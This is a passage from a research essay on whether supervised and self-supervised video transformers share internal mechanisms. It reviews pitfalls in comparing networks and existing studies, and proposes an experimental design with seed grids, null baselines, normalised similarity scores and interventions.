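The opposite error is to mistake a difference in form for a difference in computation. A two-layer network without nonlinear functions shows how easily the form can change. Its output is $W_2W_1x$, and for any invertible matrix $G$,

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2G^{-1})(GW_1).$$

Inserting $G$ changes the hidden activations from $W_1x$ to $GW_1x$ but leaves every output the same. Neuron matching, and CKA for some choices of $G$, would then suggest that the functions differ when they don't. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ alters the function but not the hidden activations.

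Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks of this kind and confirmed in simulations of nonlinear networks that two networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representations. They also found that networks that tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom and must use task-specific representations. If ordinary training favours such networks, an arbitrary $G$ may be rarer than the algebra implies.

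Rotation can hide the algorithm a network uses. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a network trained to judge whether two pairs of items stand in the same relation, both equal or both unequal. The obvious algorithm is to compare the items within each pair and then compare the results. Its steps can't be seen in the network's weights, but they become visible after a learned, reversible change of coordinates.

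Split features also cause false differences. One model's feature for moving objects may match neither the "ball" feature nor the "car" feature in another model well, yet match their sum. Comparing networks at the same layer can cause a similar problem. If one network works out a ball's direction by layer 8 and another by layer 16, patching the ball's tokens at layer 12 transfers the computed direction in the first network but only the information used to compute it in the second, even if both use the same steps.

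Differences between circuits can come from the search method rather than the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one copying task, varying only how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, which would usually suggest separate mechanisms. But connections found only for one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on words of the same frequency also gave different circuits.

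Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another, and the tests separated the two mechanisms. In the language models, the tests could still have missed very small effects or specialisation inside a component.

### Which claims about video models survive

Kowal and colleagues found that supervised and self-supervised models both have regions that follow a visible object. This describes where the models respond, but it does not establish their conclusion that mechanisms are universal. As with identical number circles, models with overlapping regions could still differ in what they do next.

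Joseph and colleagues found that physical information becomes readable at a similar depth in V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2. This finding also holds despite non-identifiability, because it doesn't depend on identifying a circuit, and despite rotation, because each model had its own probes.

The finding that V-JEPA and VideoMAE rely on local attention heads also holds up fairly well. Yang and colleagues removed a whole class of heads, so their result doesn't depend on there being only one circuit that fits. They also replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros, which helps because zeroing can exaggerate a component's importance. Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal cut a language model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while giving them values from other questions changed almost nothing. However, the shared mechanism is coarse, since it is only that both kinds of model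 collect information from neighbouring tokens. Chereddy's account of ViViT is much less certain because it rests on a single pair of bowling clips, which many other circuits might explain equally well.

Two models can also look different on a test and still compute the same way. Linear probes read the direction of time better from V-JEPA than from VideoMAE. Rotated or split features can't explain this gap, since a linear probe can combine any directions it needs. But VideoMAE may hold the information in a format that a linear probe reads badly, as apparently happened with its information about speed. The safe claim is that the direction of time is easier to read from V-JEPA. Similarly, a low CKA score between two video models would not show that their algorithms differ.

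Weak universality between supervised and self-supervised video models is untested, because nobody appears to have worked out the algorithm that either kind uses for any task. There is even less reason to expect strong universality, because it failed in networks that were trained on the same sums and differed only in their random seed.

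## How should universality across training regimes be tested?

Weak universality is still untested in video, partly because researchers have compared whichever checkpoints were available. A study designed to test it could rule out most of the false matches and false differences that such comparisons produce. The design below uses the direction of a rolling ball as an example.

### State the claim

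The claim that supervised and self-supervised video models share mechanisms is too vague to be proved wrong. A testable version specifies a variable, in what sense the mechanisms are the same, and which models the claim covers. One example is that, in base-sized video transformers trained on the same clips, supervised training from scratch and masked reconstruction produce the same features for direction of motion, and later layers use those features in the same way. The researcher also writes down beforehand which results would count against the claim. Otherwise she could look for a level of description at which the models happen to match, or generalise from two networks to all video transformers.

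The test clips need similar care, because Kim and colleagues found that an object's starting position often indicates its direction. Short paths that start all over the frame, each shown forwards and backwards, largely remove this cue.

### Train a grid of networks

All the networks share one architecture, preferably with undivided attention, and the same training videos:

| Regime | Networks | What they add |
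|---|---|---|
| Supervised from scratch | 5 seeds | The effect of labels alone |
| Masked reconstruction | 5 seeds | The effect of predicting pixels |
| Latent prediction | 5 seeds | The effect of predicting features |
| Fine-tuned | 5, each from a different masked-reconstruction network | The effect of inherited weights |
| Untrained | 5 seeds | The effect of architecture and input alone |

Without such a grid, a difference caused by data or schedule can be mistaken for an effect of the objective. *LeVJEPA* (2026), which introduces a relative of V-JEPA that needs less compute, offers a partial precedent. It compares base-sized versions of VideoMAEv2 and V-JEPA 2, both pretrained with equal total computation on the same fifth of Kinetics-710, a merged collection of Kinetics clips. The two differed by only 1.1 to 3.3 points on three benchmarks, including Something-Something-v2, and each led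 on at least one. Alrasheed and colleagues measured an 18-point gap on Something-Something-v2 between larger public versions of these models. The two comparisons use different model sizes and probes, so the contrast is only suggestive, but much of the 18-point gap may come from data and schedule.

A masked-reconstruction encoder processes only a tenth of each clip, so it can train on more clips with the same amount of computation. The researcher could fix the total computation, save checkpoints during training, and repeat the analysis on checkpoints that had trained on equal numbers of clips.

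The supervised networks pose a harder problem because they may be poorly trained. On Something-Something-v2, Tong and colleagues' network was less than half as accurate when trained from random weights as it was after masked pretraining. If such a supervised network lacked a feature for direction, the cause might be poor training rather than the labels. The gap is smaller on Kinetics, but representing motion helps less in predicting its labels. One remedy is to also test early checkpoints of the self-supervised networks, choosing those on which an action probe scores as low as it does on the supervised network. If those checkpoints have the feature, poor training is a less likely explanation for its absence from the supervised network.

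The researcher can use the fine-tuned networks to check whether a feature was inherited through shared weights. She compares each one with its known parent and with the four other masked-reconstruction networks. A feature that matches much better in the parent than in the others was probably inherited. Without this comparison, she might wrongly conclude that training with labels had produced the feature independently.

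### Set the null baselines

For the basic null baseline, the researcher shuffles the clips in one network, as Gröger and colleagues did, to exclude similarity that comes only from wide layers or too few clips. If $s$ is the observed score and $s^{(k)}$ the score after the $k$-th of $K$ shuffles, they compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \ge s\}}{K+1}.$$

With the 200 shuffles they used, $p$ can't fall below 1/201, or about 0.005. A researcher who tests 20 variables and divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 20 needs at least 399 shuffles.

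This baseline is too lenient for features tied to a place in the frame. Suppose one network has a feature for balls that roll right and another has a feature for any ball. On a clip of a ball rolling right, both respond in the same place. A free shuffle usually pairs that clip with one where the ball is elsewhere, so the overlap disappears and the two features wrongly appear to be equivalent. Researchers should therefore also run a restricted shuffle, which swaps each clip only with clips where the ball covers roughly the same area but rolls the other way. The "any ball" feature still responds in that area, so the score stays high, which shows that the features share a location but not a direction.

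Shuffling frames rules out matches based on appearance. Both networks process the same clips with the frames in the same random order, so any remaining similarity can't depend on the original motion. Repeating a single frame is a separate control. On IntPhys2, the attentive probe that Punzo and colleagues trained on V-JEPA 2.1 was unaffected by shuffling but lost 45 points when they repeated one frame, so the probe must have used several frames without relying on their order.

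Finally, pairs of untrained networks show how much similarity comes from the architecture and the input. Mahner and colleagues found that random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near zero in their study of image models. Methods that favour compact regions, such as the clustering behind Rosetta concepts, could give untrained networks a much higher score. Tests should use the highest of these baselines.

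### Measure the ceiling and normalise

Two networks trained with the same objective but different random seeds will not match perfectly. Without knowing how closely they match, a researcher might blame the objective for differences caused by random initial weights.

Estimating a ceiling requires separately trained networks. Repeated analyses of one network, which is what Mahner and colleagues used, are not enough. Supervised and self-supervised training each have their own ceiling. For scores that behave like correlations, a reasonable combined ceiling is the geometric mean of the two, $s_{\text{ceil}} = \sqrt{s_{\text{sup}}\,s_{\text{self}}}$, where $s_{\text{sup}}$ is the average score between supervised networks and $s_{\text{self}}$ is the average between self-supervised ones.

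The normalised score is then

$$U = \frac{s_{\text{cross}} - s_{\text{null}}}{s_{\text{ceil}} - s_{\text{null}}},$$

where $s_{\text{cross}}$ is the average similarity between networks with different objectives. Take an invented example. Supervised networks score 0.65 with one another, masked-reconstruction networks score 0.75, and the ceiling is therefore about 0.70. If the null is 0.10 and the cross-objective score is 0.40,

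$$U = \frac{0.40 - 0.10}{0.70 - 0.10} = 0.5.$$

Networks that differ in both objective and seed have half as much similarity above chance as networks that differ only in seed. A moderate match on every feature could give the same number, so this doesn't show that the networks share half their features.

A score of 1 here means "as similar as two seeds of the same objective", whereas in Gröger and colleagues' calibrated score it means identical representations. The ratio is unreliable when the ceiling is close to the null. With a ceiling of 0.15 and a null of 0.10, a change of 0.02 in the cross-objective score would move $U$ by 0.4. In that case the measure can't detect similarity even where it should exist.

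### Attach an interval over seeds

Five supervised and five masked-reconstruction networks give 25 cross-objective pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each network appears in five of them. The researcher should therefore resample networks instead of pairs. She draws five networks from each group with replacement, recomputes $U$ without pairing any network with itself, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting values is the interval. It will tend to be too narrow with only five networks per group, so she should also report how much $U$ changes when she leaves out each network in turn.

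The study needs at least four seeds per objective for a permutation test to give a $p$-value below 0.05. The test shuffles the objective labels among the networks, which would not change the expected result if the objective made no difference. With three seeds per objective, the six networks can be split into two equal groups in only ten ways, so the smallest possible $p$-value is 0.1, however different the groups are. With five seeds per objective, there are 126 ways, and the smallest $p$-value is about 0.008.

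### Match on one set of clips and score on another

The best match among thousands of candidates will look good even if all of them are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues bound the expected maximum of $M$ chance scores by

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \le \mu + C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the chance scores and $C$ is a constant. Take a dictionary of 6,144 features, the size that Dokme and Vishwanath used for video, with one value per clip. With 30 clips, the best of 6,144 unrelated candidates would typically correlate with a given feature at about 0.6. With 1,000 clips it would still reach about 0.12.

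To exclude such matches, the researcher pairs the features on one set of clips, fixes the pairs, and scores them on a new set. One-to-one matching would wrongly reject a feature that has split in two, so she could decide in advance to allow matches between small groups of features. The null and the ceiling must go through the same matching and scoring, or the normalised score would compare numbers computed in different ways.

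The new clips should also look different from those used for matching. Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis on photographs of cluttered scenes, and the ranking of models by universality largely held (rank correlation 0.81). For video, the researcher could match features on real clips and score them on clips of rendered balls. Related clips have to stay on the same side of the split. Punzo and colleagues, for example, kept all four clips of an IntPhys2 scene together.

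Direction of motion needs special treatment. In V-JEPA 2, Joseph and colleagues found MLP units that respond smoothly to direction, with preferred directions spread around the full circle. If two such units prefer directions that differ by an angle $\varphi$, their responses correlate at $\cos\varphi$. If each network has 16 evenly spaced units, every unit has a partner in the other network whose preferred direction is within 11.25 degrees of its own, which gives a correlation of at least 0.98. A high correlation between individual units would therefore only show that both networks have smooth tuning to direction. Comparing how the whole groups behave, including under intervention, would be more informative.

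### Intervene in both networks

Even when two features match, one of them may have no effect on its network's output. To rule this out, the researcher suppresses both features in each matched pair in the same way and measures the effect on several tasks. She measures it with readouts that she trained on the last layer and froze before suppressing any features.

Suppose that removing the feature from the supervised network lowers its scores by 30 points on direction, 6 on speed and 1 on naming the object. If removing the matching feature from the masked-reconstruction network lowered its scores by 24, 5 and 2 points, that would suggest a similar role. Drops of 3, 2 and 25 points would mean that the feature responds to the same clips but serves mainly to identify objects. Testing on a single task would not distinguish a specific effect from general damage. Removing random features with similar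 activity shows how large the effects would be by chance, and comparing pairs of networks that differ only in their random seed gives an upper limit on the similarity to expect.

The intervention should not resemble one regime's training. Blanking out patches, for example, also tests how well a network copes with missing input, which masked training might improve. Even for networks with masked training, the result is hard to predict. When Alrasheed and colleagues blanked out half the patches in clips of kitchen activities, V-JEPA 2.1 reached 61.1% accuracy and VideoMAEv2 only 8.8%. Replacing one feature's activity with its average avoids most of this problem.

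Researchers who edit features through a sparse autoencoder should compare the result with the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction rather than with the original network, because inserting the reconstruction can change the output by itself. While testing their toolkit Prisma, Joseph and colleagues found that inserting a reconstruction into CLIP sometimes lowered the model's loss.

### Fit any map without the tested variable

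A trained map between two networks can create the correspondence it is supposed to test. If the clips used to train it show balls rolling in every direction, the map can learn to turn the first network's code for "left" into the second's, even if the codes have nothing else in common.

The researcher can rule this out by fitting the map only on balls that roll right, varying their colour, speed and position. She then passes activations from balls rolling left through the map and checks whether the second network's readout gives "left". Success would be strong evidence, because the map had no leftward examples from which to learn the translation.

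A failure would be much weaker evidence than a success. If the fitting clips do not vary along some direction in activation space, they cannot determine how the linear map should treat that direction. If the first network stores leftward motion there, the map may fail to carry it over to the second network even when the two networks work identically. If the map also fails between two supervised networks trained from different seeds, the test is uninformative. The researcher could then run a weaker test by fitting the map on four of eight directions of motion and testing it on the other four.

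### What each outcome would support

| Outcome | Justified claim |
|---|---|
| Same-objective networks score no higher than the null | None: the measure can't detect sharing |
| Cross-objective score above the shuffled-clip null, but not above untrained networks | The similarity may come from architecture and input |
| Score above every null, with the interval for $U$ between 0 and 1 | The networks share some structure, and the objective affects how much |
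| Fine-tuned network matches its parent far better than other networks | Fine-tuning kept inherited features |
| $U$ close to 1, but interventions have different effects | The networks share features but use them differently |
| $U$ close to 1 and interventions have similar effects | The features play a similar causal role in the tested models |
| Low $U$, but interventions on the same variable have similar effects | The networks may follow a common principle with different features |
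| Similar effects, and a map carries over the variable left out of its fitting data | The networks also share how that variable relates to others |

A positive result for direction would apply only to that variable, in the architecture and at the model size tested. None of these results would justify calling a mechanism "universal in video transformers". To call direction features universal across training regimes, a researcher would have to repeat the test with other architectures and other videos.

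### How the existing video studies score

The table omits the same-objective ceiling and the test of a map on a variable left out of its fitting data because none of the main video studies reports either.

| Study | Regimes | Matched training | Null or control | New clips or tasks | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kowal and colleagues | Labels, masked reconstruction, video-text | No | Average of all combinations | Not for the matches | Masking in each model, effects not compared |
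| Joseph and colleagues | Latent prediction, masked reconstruction | No | Random subspaces | Yes, for probes | V-JEPA 2 only |
| Punzo and colleagues | Latent prediction, masked reconstruction, generation | Size only | Shuffled frames, repeated frame, shuffled labels | Yes | None |
| Alrasheed and colleagues | Latent prediction, masked reconstruction, video-text; labels in an appendix | Approximate size only | Repeated frame, noise | Second dataset | None |
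| Kim and colleagues | Latent prediction, masked reconstruction, image-text, video-text | No | Random direction of change | Yes, for probes | None |
| Gröger and colleagues, video test | Masked reconstruction, fine-tuned | Shared pretraining | Shuffled clips, corrected for layer search | No matching step | None |
| Alam | Masked reconstruction | One model | Random vector, angle only | Yes | One model |
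| Yang and colleagues | Latent prediction, masked reconstruction | Size and depth only | Random sets of heads | Three further tasks | The same in four models |

### What public checkpoints allow

With public checkpoints, a researcher can state the claim, set most of the null baselines, score matches on new clips, intervene on the models and test maps between them. She can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data. She usually can't measure a ceiling either, because developers seldom release several seeds of one model. The result would apply only to the particular ViViT and V-JEPA checkpoints she tested.

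This work takes little compute. Punzo and colleagues needed 0.4 to 0.8 hours on one A100 to extract features from 1,012 IntPhys2 clips with the largest version of each encoder, and 2.1 to 5.7 hours for 9,886 clips from Minimal Video Pairs. Linear and MLP probes on the largest V-JEPA 2.1 took 0.1 to 2.2 hours per benchmark on an ordinary computing node. Attentive probes took the most compute, at 23 to 86 GPU-hours for four layers. The permutation tests can reuse stored activations, so they need no further passes through the encoders.

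The full grid requires retraining. Kowal and colleagues give the cost of one pass through a base-sized VideoMAE as 180.5 billion operations. A training step costs roughly three times as much as a plain pass, so training on the 220,847 clips of Something-Something-v2 for 200 rounds takes about

$$3 \times 180.5\times10^{9} \times 220{,}847 \times 200 \approx 2.4\times10^{19}$$

operations. At $10^{14}$ operations per second, a plausible rate for one A100, this is about 66 hours, or 133 if the published figure counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Twenty trained networks with the same budget would need roughly 1,300 to 2,700 GPU-hours. Reading and decoding video could raise this considerably.

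Short training runs may be enough for this test. In *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), halving V-JEPA 2's training from 240,000 steps to 120,000 changed its average accuracy on four benchmarks only from 74.6% to 74.4%. The model's features may still have been changing at 120,000 steps, though, which the researcher could check by comparing saved checkpoints.

Network size is a harder constraint. Joseph and colleagues found no reliable jump in physical plausibility in the smaller VideoMAE-v2 models. A negative result in a grid of base-sized models might therefore reflect limited capacity.

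The researcher could use less compute by taking the public base-sized VideoMAE pretrained on Something-Something-v2 and training only five supervised networks with the same architecture on the same clips. This would take about 330 to 660 GPU-hours by the same calculation. It would give a supervised ceiling and remove the shared weights, but with a single self-supervised network, she still couldn't measure how much masked-reconstruction networks vary.

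### Tools

Prisma is the natural starting point because it gives ViViT and V-JEPA a common interface. Its hooks let a researcher record or change activations while a network runs, so the same script can suppress a component in both models. Prisma supports more than 75 image and video transformers, includes tools for circuit analysis, and follows the naming conventions of TransformerLens, a widely used toolkit for language models.

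Video activations can take up a lot of storage. For a ViViT clip of 3,136 tokens, each represented by 768 two-byte numbers, the activations take up 4.8 megabytes per layer, so 10,000 clips need 48 gigabytes per layer. Prisma can either store activations or recompute them during training. Recomputing saves memory but takes longer.

The researcher would have to train her own dictionaries for the video models, and settings from language models may not suit them. Joseph and colleagues found that dictionaries for one CLIP model needed about 500 active features per image patch to explain as much variance as language dictionaries do with far fewer. With a limit of 64 or 128 active features, some features still responded to several unrelated things. For a fair comparison, the two video dictionaries should explain similar shares of their networks' variance, even if that requires different limits on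 active features.

Joseph and colleagues name only ViViT and V-JEPA as video models that Prisma supports, so studying VideoMAE would require either an adapter or NNsight, a general tool for intervening in neural networks. Their paper also describes no routine for matching features between models or computing null baselines, so the researcher would have to write that code herself. She could test it on Prisma's toy image transformers, which have one to four layers, before running it on video models.
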